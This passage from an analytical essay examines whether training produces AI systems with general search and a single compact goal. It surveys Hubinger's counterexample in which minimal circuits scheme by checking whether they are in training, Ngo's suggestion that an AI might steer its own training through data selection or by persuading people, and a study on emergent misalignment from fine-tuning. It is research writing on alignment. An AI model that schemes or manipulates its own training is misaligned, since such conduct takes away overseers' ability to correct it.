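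After this concession, the case for search depends less on simplicity. An efficient planner may be worth the computation it uses because it performs well, even if training has no preference for short programs. But even an efficient planner needs sequential steps. In the driver example, A* visits 51 junctions one after another, more than the 50 steps in Vendrov's description of a network.

### What a penalty on computation changes

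A training method could favor programs that are both short and fast. Suppose it scored each program by its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its number of steps, with lower scores being better, and suppose merge sort's code were 300 bits longer than bogosort's. With 20 items, merge sort's speed advantage would be worth only about 55 bits, so bogosort would score better. With 100 items, the advantage would be worth more than 500 bits, so merge sort would score better. If the score instead rose by one bit for every shuffle or comparison, merge sort would score better with as few as six items. Which program the method favors therefore depends on the size of the problem and on how steeply the penalty rises with the number of steps.

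In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger (2019) asked whether a strong preference for speed would prevent scheming, which he calls deception. A scheming model has to check whether it is still in training, which takes computation time that an honest model doesn't need. Paul Christiano had therefore conjectured that the fastest solution to a problem would not be deceptive. Hubinger took "fastest" to mean the smallest circuit, a loop-free arrangement of simple operations called gates.

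Hubinger's counterexample uses tasks such as "classify this image according to these labeled examples", with different examples each time. The fastest way to handle enough of these tasks may be to train a small model on the examples and then run it, but selecting for a fast training procedure doesn't guarantee that the models it finds are fast. Hubinger combines all the tasks into one large task that starts by picking one at random. The smallest circuit that reaches a given average score on the separate tasks is then also the smallest that reaches this score on the combined task. If its internal training procedure produces a deceptive model for even one of the tasks, the smallest circuit can behave deceptively.

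The argument holds only if search, or learning, is the fastest approach. One commenter on Hubinger's essay objected that favoring speed should remove all unnecessary computation, including the search, and leave only its result. A circuit could identify its task and apply a stored policy. Hubinger replied that a table of stored answers would take too many gates, and that some sets of tasks are too large to store, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. The commenter agreed that a table wouldn't work for unlimited inputs, but expected the fastest solution to be a combination of very good heuristics.

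A rough calculation shows when a table is smaller than a search. A complete table for 30-bit inputs has about 10⁹ entries. In a simple construction, a circuit that simulates a program running for t steps needs roughly t² gates. Ignoring constant factors, a search of 10,000 steps takes 10⁸ gates, fewer than the table has entries, but a search of 100,000 steps takes 10¹⁰. For 60-bit inputs, a search could run for about a billion steps before the table became smaller. Most realistic inputs are much longer than 60 bits, so complete tables are rarely practical. But the calculation doesn't estimate the size of a set of heuristics that each cover many inputs, which is the alternative the commenter had in mind.

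Vendrov points out that gradient descent keeps the computation per pass fixed and looks for the best policy within that limit, so real training doesn't look for the smallest circuit either. How much computation a stored rule uses then depends on the architecture. In an ordinary network, nearly every weight takes part in every pass, so even a rule that doesn't apply uses some of the available computation. A mixture-of-experts model runs only some of its parts on each piece of text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) analyzes an example with 91 billion parameters, of which about 11 billion are active at a time. A design like this reduces the computation needed to keep many specialized rules, which could favor heuristics within a single pass.

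### What written reasoning adds

Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and read each token back as input before producing the next. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its answer. It gives the model the loop that a single forward pass lacks, because the same weights process the results of earlier steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) compares each written token to a state that the model carries forward.

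Theorists have worked out how much this adds. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey results on idealized transformers that have a fixed number of layers but can read inputs of any length. If the precision of their numbers grows only slowly with the length of the input, those that answer directly can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. The number of intermediate steps then determines what else they can do:

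| Written steps for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits |
| About log n | Still only problems within reach of fixed-depth circuits |
| About n | Every problem that takes time proportional to n, and none that needs more than about n² |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that take at most some fixed power of n in time |

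For an input of a million tokens, the base-2 logarithm of the length is about 20, so a few written steps add little, while a long chain adds a great deal. The two lower rows assume a simplified form of attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier text. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, as of August 2026 no one had proved that fixed-depth circuits can't solve everything in the bottom row, though most theorists believe they can't.

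The proofs show how text can replace a loop. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing symbols. To imitate it, the transformer writes down each symbol and each movement of the head. When it needs the symbol at the current position, it adds up the movements to locate the head, then looks up what the machine wrote the last time the head was there. The text serves as the machine's memory, and every step uses the same weights.

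*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T written steps can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Its experiments include iterated squaring, in which each result is the input to the next calculation. Without written steps, the transformers had to be very deep to do such tasks, or couldn't do them at all.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply the same idea to planning. If widely believed conjectures hold, shallow circuits can't solve a standard planning problem in which an agent chooses a sequence of actions whose results are partly random. They conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one forward pass. They measure depth by counting operations that each combine at most two numbers. By this count, one pass of Google's Gemma 3 27B has a depth of at most 11,662. Vendrov's figure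 of 50 steps is much lower because each of his steps contains many such operations.

A formula from Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, shows how much more depth written reasoning provides. For one pass of a standard transformer,

$$\text{depth} \approx L\,(4\log_2 d + \log_2 n + 17),$$

where L is the number of layers, d is the number of values that represent each token, and n is the length of the text. The logarithms appear because adding many numbers in pairs takes few rounds. For example, 1,024 numbers take ten. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values per token and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of about 5,160. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest sequence of dependent operations grows to about 50 million.

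Turner's point about loops therefore still holds for a single forward pass, but not for a model that reasons in writing. Such a model also largely meets the condition under which Vendrov accepted the argument from reusing a planner. In the games example, its weights could again store one round of search instead of ten. But writing out the steps takes time, and a standard transformer can send results from its late layers back to its early ones only through the tokens it writes.

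Some newer designs put the loop inside the network. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites results that looped transformers can match any deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations. Sheffield and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI's Astra may be a looped transformer. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so any loop is short. Longer loops would let a network plan at length without writing the steps down, and would again reduce the number of separate copies it has to learn.

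### Whether reasoning models use the loop to search

The theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, not what training produces. Developers can train a transformer to search. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes Searchformer, which learned to imitate the steps of the A* search algorithm on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. It then learned to solve the puzzles in fewer steps. But its training data contained the search steps, so the example doesn't show that a simplicity bias would produce search without them.

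Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had 27 language models play a game won by the first player to get four pieces in a row on a 4 × 9 board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to turn each trace into a tree of the moves and replies the model considered. Models with larger trees tended to win more often. GPT-OSS-120B played at two levels of reasoning effort with the same weights, and it searched more and won more at the higher level.

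The models benefited mainly from considering more candidate moves, not from looking further ahead. Their deepest lines averaged between 1 and 3.5 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each chosen move from the tree. One method scored the positions at the ends of the lines and worked backward, assuming that each side would choose its best move. A simpler method scored only the position right after each candidate move, and it predicted better for every model they could test. On turns where only one method was right, the simpler one was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. When the researchers deleted parts of the written reasoning, the choice of move again depended mostly on the shallow parts.

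These models compared options, but their choices resembled a heuristic judgment of each option more than deep planning. The analysis excluded proprietary models such as GPT-5, which show only summaries of their reasoning, and it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Still, it shows that a model can write out a deep search without basing its decision on that search.

Vendrov's question about whether search is worth the computation also applies to written reasoning. A model can spend a fixed amount of computation on one long chain that backtracks from dead ends, or on many separate attempts from which it picks the best. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and Alvarez-Melis (2025) found that backtracking did worse on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, but better on Sudoku. They found that training on fixed examples of search can lock a model into a poor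 strategy and discourage reasoning that it would otherwise do without writing it down. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that separate attempts do better on math and coding problems mainly because a single chain explores a limited range of solutions. Search is therefore worth the computation on some tasks and not on others, even when a model has a loop.

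### A general planner does not need a general goal

In the four-in-a-row games, the goal came from the instructions, which explained how to win. A user could ask the same model to lose as fast as possible or to plan a train journey, and it could use much of the same reasoning. The theorems about written steps also apply regardless of the goal. A model can therefore have a general-purpose planner and take its goal from each prompt, without pursuing one goal in every context.

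Limiting computation at run time may even favor having several goals. Extra goals take few bits to store and add little computation if the agent uses only one at a time. An agent whose only goal is a high score needs fewer bits, but in each game it has to work out that coins raise the score before it can plan how to reach one. An agent that stores "get the coin" as its goal for that game can start planning immediately. The single-goal agent could avoid the delay by storing the fact that coins raise the score. The two agents would then act alike until coins stopped raising the score. At that point, only the single-goal agent would have a reason to look for something else.

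## Shared machinery without a shared objective

An agent that stores "get the coin" as its goal in one game and "build the highest tower" in another can use the same vision, world model and planner in both. Premise 3 leaves out this kind of agent, since its comparison is only between a single goal and a separate set of rules for every game. Most of the reduction in description length in that comparison came from sharing the machinery, which an agent with several goals can also do. A preference for short descriptions might therefore unify how a system perceives and plans without unifying its goals.

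### Pope's goal generator

Quintin Pope made this objection in 2022, in reply to johnswentworth's claim that compactness probably rules out a spread of situation-specific computations. He accepted johnswentworth's reason for expecting search, which is that a search procedure compresses a huge number of plans. Pope argued that an agent can compress its goals in the same way. Instead of memorizing a goal for each situation, it can have a goal generator, which takes in the situation and the agent's beliefs and returns the goals to pursue there:

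$$\text{situation} \xrightarrow{\ \text{generator}\ } \text{goal} \xrightarrow{\ \text{search}\ } \text{plan}$$

For example, the game-playing agent might have the generator "go for whatever flashes when touched", which produces the goal "get the coin" in one game, "get the gem" in another and "hit the target" in a third. The agent stores one short rule but has a different goal in each game. Pope expected the goals to resemble whatever earned reward in similar training situations. He thought such an agent would be close to the spread of computations that johnswentworth had ruled out, though it would think in more sophisticated ways than that phrase suggests.

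Another commenter asked why a generator would be simpler than a fixed objective. Pope answered that a generator is simpler than memorizing each goal, which is a different comparison. Suppose a generator takes 400 bits and each memorized goal takes 80. The generator is shorter than the list once there are more than five goals, but a single fixed objective of 50 bits is shorter than both. So Pope's argument shows that context-dependent goals can have a short description, which is enough to answer the claim that compactness rules them out, but it doesn't show that they have the shortest one.

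### Whether "winning" is a goal

Thane Ruthenis replied that a generator of this kind is itself a goal. Someone whose goal is winning will try to checkmate the opponent in chess and outscore the other team in football. These aims are local versions of one objective, and "winning" seems a reasonable name for it.

Pope answered that a generator and its outputs are different kinds of thing. A goal is a state of the world that the agent's search steers toward, while a generator is a process that produces goals. He compared calling a generator an objective to calling a search procedure a plan, or calling a GPT model a collection of sentences. An observer who watches someone play many games may notice a common pattern and label it "winning", but the process that produces the pattern need not contain winning as a goal. A cook who follows the rule "use whatever is in season" will make asparagus soup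 in spring and roast squash in the fall, but the rule isn't a dish, and the cook doesn't need a further aim that both dishes serve.

Ruthenis first concluded that the disagreement was only about words, but then identified a real difference. In Ruthenis's view, an agent starts with a goal such as "be a winner", and its ordinary planner turns this into "win at chess", then "win this game", then "make this move". The early steps look like choosing goals and the later ones like solving problems, with no sharp line between them. Ruthenis considers an agent that starts with a generator, with no goal behind it, an odd special case.

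Both accounts can predict the same behavior in familiar games, since in either case the agent sees a chessboard and tries for checkmate. To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need situations where the predictions differ.

An experiment could combine several games' goals in one level, so that the agent has to give up some of one to get more of another. Suppose the agent will give up three coins to add a story to its tower, and two stories to reach the exit. If it weighs these goals by a stable rule, it should give up six coins to reach the exit, whether the level looks like the coin game or the tower game. If each goal has its own trigger, these exchange rates need not be consistent, and the agent may pursue whichever goal the scene triggers most strongly. For Ruthenis's example, the experiment could be a tournament in which deliberately losing a chess match makes it possible to win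 two football matches. An agent that wants as many wins as possible would lose the chess match deliberately, while one whose generator returns "checkmate this opponent" would not.

Stable trade-offs would be evidence that an agent has a single objective, but not that the objective is compact. An agent could consistently maximize a weighted sum of twenty goals. If each goal took 50 bits to identify and its weight took another 10, the objective would take 1,200 bits to specify.

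Researchers could also test whether the agent pursues the common thread in a new context, such as a game in which coins lower the score. An agent whose goal is a high score should stop collecting coins once it discovers this, while a generator that learned from the earlier games might keep returning "get the coin". The researchers would have to check that the agent can predict the effect of coins, since otherwise a failure might only show ignorance. They would also have to leave the goal out of the instructions. If an agent passed both tests in a wide range of new games, the distinction between goals and generators would explain little more about its behavior, and "winning" would be a fair description of its goal.

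### The length of twenty goals

In the games example, the shared machinery took 1,000,000 bits and the single goal took 50. Suppose another agent has the same machinery but twenty goals, one for each type of game. Each goal needs a 50-bit pointer to a concept the agent already has and a 30-bit trigger that identifies where the goal applies. Thirty bits are enough to pick out one of about a billion contexts. The twenty goals take 1,600 bits, 1,550 more than the single goal, which makes the whole policy about 0.15% longer.

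With 1,000 games, and 2,000 bits of rules per game for the bag of heuristics, the totals are:

| Policy | Length in bits | Shorter than separate rules from |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | 1,000,050 | 501 games |
| Twenty goals | 1,001,600 | 501 games |
| A separate goal for every game | 1,080,000 | 521 games |
| Separate rules for every game | 2,000,000 | – |

So even an agent with 1,000 different goals has a much shorter description than the separate rules. Compression is a strong reason to expect shared machinery once training is varied enough, but a much weaker reason to expect a single goal.

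These numbers are illustrative, and how much 1,550 bits matter depends on how strongly training penalizes each extra bit. If simplicity matters only because it leaves parameters free for other uses, a difference of 0.15% is negligible. If each extra bit halves a policy's probability, the agent with one goal is 2¹⁵⁵⁰ times as likely as any particular agent with twenty. If it takes 100 extra bits to halve the probability, the agent with one goal is about 46,000 times as likely, and if it takes 1,000, it is about 3 times as likely.

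There may also be many more ways to have twenty goals than to have one. In each type of game, several goals might fit the training data equally well, such as getting the coin, touching something yellow or reaching the place where the coin usually is. If 215 goals fit in each of the twenty types, there are about 2¹⁵⁵ possible combinations. If every ten extra bits halve a policy's probability, these combinations together cancel the advantage of a lone single-goal policy. With a weaker penalty, some combination of twenty goals would be more likely than the single goal. If several single goals also fit the data, the combinations would have to outweigh all of them together.

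The single-goal agent also loses its advantage in length if it saves time by storing what raises the score in each type of game. At 80 bits per type, the stored facts and the goal would take 1,650 bits, and the agent with twenty goals would be 50 bits shorter.

### People as a test case

Both sides of this debate use humans as an example. johnswentworth estimated that tens of simple proxies generate all human values. Alex Turner asked whether a "proxy" meant a hardwired reward circuit, and johnswentworth said it roughly did.

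That answer limits what the estimate can show. A reward circuit helps train a person's values, but it isn't one of them. A few dozen circuits that respond to things like food, warmth and other people's smiles could train someone to care about a particular friend, a football club and honesty. In Pope's terms, johnswentworth estimated the size of a process that generates goals, so the estimate is compatible with a large number of goals.

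Turner, by contrast, had cited people as evidence against constant search for a simple objective. He and Pope had developed an account of human motivation called shard theory. According to the summary in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), past reward creates values, which are influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. For example, when someone tells a joke and a friend smiles, the joker's brain registers a reward. This strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to the joke, creating an influence, or shard, that favors friendship in similar situations. Pope reported that his goals seemed to depend on his surroundings, and that he wasn't aware of any simple objective that stayed the same across them. This is weak evidence, since people can't observe most of what their brains store.

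Human planning seems to be general. johnswentworth pointed out that people can take on almost any goal or job and figure out how to accomplish it. A person can use much the same reasoning to plan a wedding, fix a bicycle or win at chess. At least on the surface, people therefore resemble an agent that uses shared machinery to pursue many goals.

People's trade-offs also seem inconsistent. Many think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley toward one person to save several others, but wrong to push someone in front of the trolley for the same purpose. They may also agree that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. A single compact objective with stable trade-offs would not normally produce this combination of views, although errors in reasoning could.

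Turner acknowledged that people and neural networks have different inductive biases. In particular, gradient descent doesn't have to specify a network through anything like DNA, so the small number of human reward circuits is weak evidence about how many goals a network will learn.

### How separate goals might merge

*Value Formation* (Ruthenis, 2022) describes how a system might start with many goals and unify them later. It begins with an agent that has many heuristics, each of which recommends actions based on one part of the world. The heuristics come to share a world model because pooling information improves predictions. For example, a heuristic about mice works better if it can use another heuristic's information about cats. The heuristics also develop a common channel that settles which of them acts when they conflict. But there is no pressure for their inner workings to become readable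 to the rest of the agent.

When the agent then develops general-purpose search, training can't easily direct the search toward reward. The agent may have no concept of reward yet, and bypassing the heuristics would throw away most of what it has learned. So at this stage the heuristics direct the shared search, each toward its own local goal.

Ruthenis expects this stage to be temporary. As the search improves, it identifies what the heuristics are for and compiles their separate goals into one. An agent whose heuristics take turns controlling the search would keep undoing its own work. Checking a long list of contextual behaviors and resolving their conflicts would also be slow. A unified goal could guide the agent in situations where none of its old contexts apply. Training might also reward the merging directly, since each local goal alone is a poor proxy for reward.

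An agent risks undoing its own work only if its goals conflict. Suppose it will pay to swap a coin for a gem, a gem for a tower and a tower for a coin. Someone could repeat these trades until the agent had nothing left. But if each game takes place separately, as in the games example, the agent never has to choose between coins and towers, so it loses nothing by lacking a rule for that choice. An agent that runs a business would face such choices constantly. The pressure to unify goals therefore depends on both how many different tasks training includes and how often it makes the goals conflict.

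Ruthenis also conceded that the unified goal need not be simple. When asked about an agent that values both diamonds and ice cream, Ruthenis said it would set an exchange rate between them and maximize the weighted sum, because some goals can't be merged any further. That sum is a single objective with many parts, like the 1,200-bit one above.

### Ngo on systematic values

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) gives a reason to expect the objective to become simpler as well. It describes a process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo compares this to scientific progress, in which physicists learned to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists learned to explain many animal traits by their effect on reproduction. His clearest example for values is utilitarians, who start with much the same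 moral intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions. Similarly, a person who loved winning games as a child may come to want achievement in general.

When scientists simplify their beliefs, they have to keep them consistent with the data. Ngo argues that an agent simplifying its values is instead constrained by how much it wants to preserve the values and goals it already has, which he calls conservatism. Utilitarianism requires people to give up some strong intuitions, so it appeals mainly to those who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism.

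Ngo expects training to give an AI a mixture of values at first, such as obedience, honesty, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. Most of these would keep its behavior acceptable. But an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to see all three as cases of gaining power over the world. Merging values could also be beneficial, for example if obedience and human morality combined into doing what people would want under ideal conditions. Gradient descent might merge values through simplicity bias, as in grokking. The AI might also merge them deliberately, by reasoning about which new values best summarize its current ones.

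This is also his reply to people who find shard theory reassuring. Even if an AI has many values now, including good ones, bargaining between shards could leave some of them with almost no influence. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, decide that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever that is useful.

### Objections to systematization

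In a comment on Ngo's essay, Ruthenis questioned why a mind would want to make this change. If an agent cares about X, Y and Z, finding a simple principle W behind them gives it no reason to start caring about W instead. Ruthenis had moved away from the earlier model and now thought that agents translate their values into more abstract terms mainly to save effort. Someone who cares only about Alice and Bob might promote economic growth because it helps them both, but an ideal agent would stop promoting growth if it no longer helped them. People sometimes forget the original reason, and Ruthenis regarded this as value drift.

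Ngo replied that narrow values are often too vague to settle hard cases. Someone with two conflicting moral rules may have no way to choose between them, and may be unsure what counts as lying. A broader principle can resolve both problems. He expects capable minds to notice and correct parts of their thinking that don't make sense.

Other commenters thought agents could handle such conflicts without a broader principle. One asked why an agent shouldn't go with whichever value feels stronger at the time, as people often do. Another suggested adding special cases, such as "in this situation, rule X beats rule Y". Chess experts seem to learn this way, since they add more exceptions to their principles as they improve.

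But special cases take up space. Twenty goals can form 190 pairs. If recording which goal wins takes 20 bits per pair, that adds 3,800 bits, more than twice as much as the goals themselves. Giving each goal a 10-bit weight adds only 200 bits. A preference for short descriptions could therefore push an agent with many conflicts toward a common scale for its goals, but the agent could still keep all twenty.

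Ngo himself questions how much simpler an AI would become by adopting simpler values. "Maximize welfare" is a short phrase, but acting on it may require a more complex model of how different actions affect welfare. He thinks settling the question would take a more sophisticated notion of simplicity. In the games example, merging twenty goals into one saves at most 1,550 bits, so the whole policy would become longer if the change made the shared machinery even 0.16% longer.

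He is less worried about the computation needed at run time. A utilitarian can usually follow stored rules of thumb instead of calculating the consequences of every action. An agent with narrow values may also have to think for a long time about how they apply to a new case.

In 2024, Ngo argued that intelligence involves compressing one's representations of the world, and that the same pressure would apply to goals. A commenter replied with an example in which compression shortens the description of a goal without changing what the AI pursues. An AI has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10. If it learns the concept of an even number, it can store its goal in fewer bits, but it still accepts the same five numbers. Another commenter noted that more intelligent creatures can represent more things, and that dogs seem to have more complex goals than single-celled organisms do.

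Ngo answered that a goal often can't stay the same when the agent's concepts change. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round has to choose a replacement. Given the new concepts, going into space, reaching the poles and exploring the unknown are all simpler goals than the old one, which would now need elaborate assumptions about a flat earth. This example shows how learning can change a goal and why the replacement might be simple. But it applies to goals that rest on mistaken or unclear concepts, and "get the coin" stays clear however much the agent learns about games.

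Simplification could also make goals narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. Suppose an AI that values resources in general goes through further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that is simpler, the broader value may disappear. Ngo adds that once an agent has merged all but one of its values, the remaining one will account for a large share of their total complexity, so discarding it becomes attractive. If nineteen of the twenty goals merged into one 50-bit goal, the last 80-bit goal would make up about 60% of what remained. But dropping it would save 80 bits both before and after the merger, so if training penalizes each bit equally, the larger share adds no pressure to drop it.

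Evidence from people suggests that intelligence alone doesn't lead to systematic values. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt asked twelve groups of people about disgusting but harmless acts, including a private sexual act with a dead chicken. Students at the University of Pennsylvania were the only group in which a majority (73%) found that act permissible, usually because it harmed nobody. Many working-class adults a few blocks away were puzzled that anyone would ask them to justify their disapproval. One commenter suggested that scientific thinking teaches people to look for general principles, a habit they then apply to morality. Ngo observes that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and he warns against generalizing too much from moral values.

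### Why an agent might keep several goals

Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative about their values than people are. Human brains have less capacity and less data than large neural networks, so people may need simplicity more to reach the same level of ability. Hubinger suggests that larger networks are more biased toward simplicity, which would imply the opposite. Neither offers measurements of goals.

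In *Coalitional agency* (2024), Ngo explores how an agent's goals might resist unification. He treats them as parties that negotiate with one another and with a general drive to make the agent's goals more systematic. A goal that gains influence early can remain influential, much as his childhood goals still affect his behavior. On this account, an agent ends up with an extremely simple goal only if the drive toward systematic goals has overwhelming bargaining power.

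The account assumes that individual goals can act somewhat like agents that are aware of their situation and want to survive. Ngo acknowledges that this is speculative and less plausible for simpler goals. The account also assumes that the agent can influence its own training, since otherwise gradient descent could change its goals without any negotiation. Ngo suggests that an AI might influence its training by selecting its own training data, controlling which actions it explores, or persuading people to change the training. None of these would help a small game-playing network that is unaware it is being trained.

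In his more recent notes, *distributed vs centralized agents* (2026), Ngo says that centralized agents, whose parts follow a central authority, are more efficient, while distributed agents, whose parts act more independently, are more robust in situations nobody predicted. If he is right, training on varied and unpredictable tasks could favor keeping some goals separate, even though in the original argument, variety favors a single one. Ngo hasn't yet found a way to define robustness precisely, so there is no equivalent of the break-even calculation for this trade-off.

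## What has been found inside trained networks

The debate over whether an agent's goals merge relies mostly on thought experiments and comparisons with people. Trained networks can provide more direct evidence, although most research on their internals concerns skills, such as adding numbers, rather than goals. That research still shows when a general solution displaces a collection of special cases, as the compression argument predicts, and when it doesn't.

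### How a network stops memorizing

Modular addition is addition on a clock face, so on a 12-hour clock 9 + 7 = 4. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add on a clock with 113 positions, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The networks soon got all the training pairs right but most of the others wrong. They became almost perfect on the other 70% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This delayed improvement on unseen pairs is the standard example of grokking.

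By analyzing the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the networks had learned. A network turns each of the two numbers, a and b, into angles and adds the angles. It then gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a + b - c)\right),$$

where k is a frequency and αₖ is the weight the network gives it. The network in their main experiment used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1, its highest possible value. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5, while an answer that is one too high scores about −2. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

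The network developed the general method gradually while it still relied on memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorized answers.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose an explanation for why the network ends up using the general method. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into scores, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores with small weights. Training raises the scores of right answers, because confident right answers have a lower loss, while weight decay shrinks all the weights. Together, these pressures strengthen efficient circuits and weaken inefficient ones.

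A circuit that memorizes needs more weight for every new example, but the general method doesn't. So there should be a critical training set size below which memorizing is more efficient. For instance, if memorizing takes one unit of weight per example and the general method takes 2,000 units in total, the critical size is 2,000 examples. This is the same kind of break-even point as in the games example, with weights instead of bits.

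Varma and colleagues tested this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize. As the training set grew, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, whereas networks that used the general method did not. The theory also predicts that a network can lose a general method, so they trained networks on all the pairs and then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell almost to zero, an effect they call ungrokking. The strength of weight decay did not affect how small the subset had to be. With training sets near the critical size, at least 6 of 200 networks ended up with a mixture of the memorizing and general circuits, and their accuracy was middling.

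Ungrokking suggests that a general solution lasts only if training stays varied. An agent that learned a general method from many games might revert to special cases if it were later trained on only a few.

However, Varma and colleagues expect a less clear division between methods in realistic settings. Modular addition has an efficient method that the network learns slowly and an inefficient one that it learns quickly, with nothing in between. A language model needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, and these probably vary widely in efficiency and in how quickly the model learns them.

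### What later work changed

The explanation by Varma and colleagues depends on weight decay, but networks can grok without it. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports grokking on modular addition and subtraction with no weight decay, while the weight norm kept rising.

 

More often, the norm falls. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), the typical norm when networks began to generalize was 42% of its value when they finished memorizing.

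Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, partly reconcile these results. They held the norm fixed throughout training and found that networks grokked at every value within 15% of the usual one, but raising the norm by 10% roughly doubled the time they took to grok. In these networks, the norm determined when the general method took over, not whether it did. Adding a normalization layer, a standard part of language models, changed the effect.

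Learning a general rule doesn't always leave a network with smaller weights than memorizing the examples does. On a parity task in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), networks had learned the general rule by the time they memorized the examples, and their weights ended up larger than they were at that point.

In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues showed that networks can learn the same method while using different numbers of neurons. They trained networks on a clock with 31 positions, using many procedures for calculating and applying weight changes. Every procedure that led to grokking produced the same angle method. With a standard procedure, the first layer effectively used about 154 of its 256 neurons. Making the learning signal equally strong for every neuron raised this number to 254, while test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to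 97.6%.

Training produced the same algorithm each time, but how much of the network it occupied depended on details of the training procedure. Networks with smaller circuits adapted to subtraction about twice as fast, largely because they could use neurons that had hardly been used before.

### Which general rule wins

In modular addition, the only rival to the general method is memorization. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied a task with two competing rules. Their transformers had to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so the question form of "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" starts with "Does". A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which here is "doesn't". Both rules gave the same answer for every question in the training data.

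The networks also had to copy some statements unchanged, and the rule they used for questions depended on these statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, as the unicorn example does, none of the 50 networks learned the correct rule. When all of them did, the networks strongly favored it. Word order is a poor guide to which verb goes with which noun in such statements, so tracking sentence structure helped the networks predict them, and they then used that structure for questions too.

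When the copied statements were a mixture, some networks settled on the correct rule and others on the crude one, depending on their random starting weights. Still others kept switching between the two during training. All of them were perfect on familiar kinds of questions throughout. Networks that saw only a few different sentence structures tended to memorize them.

According to the compression argument, varied training should favor a general solution. In these experiments, variety did favor rules over memorization, but only a particular kind of variety favored the correct rule over the crude one.

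### A narrow and a general solution in a language model

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small data set, allows a similar comparison in a much larger model. A language model trained on bad behavior in one area often starts to behave badly in others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why models learn the broad behavior when the narrow one seems to fit the data just as well. They fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

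Training the model to give bad medical advice without making it broadly misaligned was difficult. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work. The model still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad medical advice, and with a smaller share it learned neither behavior well. The researchers succeeded only by penalizing changes to the model's answers outside medicine. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

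The general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one, with a smaller change to the weights. Its performance also declined more slowly when the researchers added random noise to that change. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became broadly misaligned again.

A small weight change and resistance to noise are both signs of parameter simplicity, so the results fit the idea that training favors a simple general solution over a conditional one. But premise 2 is about solutions that fit the data equally well, and here the general solution fit better. That better fit could explain why training produced it, even without a simplicity bias.

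In the comments on the study, one of the researchers and a reader proposed an explanation for the better fit. A narrow model has to classify each question as medical or not, and some questions, such as one about jaw pain, are borderline. If the model lowers the probability of the expected bad answer to 95% of what it would otherwise be, its loss rises by about 0.05. If it misclassifies a question and lowers that probability to 1% of what it would otherwise be, its loss rises by 4.6, as much as about 90 borderline cases. A model that always gives bad advice avoids both increases. The researchers hadn't yet tested this explanation.

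If it is correct, conditions have a disadvantage beyond the bits needed to store them. The agent with twenty goals needed a 30-bit trigger for each goal, and it would also lose reward when a trigger failed. This would favor a single goal more strongly than the comparison of lengths suggests, at least where it is hard to tell which context applies.

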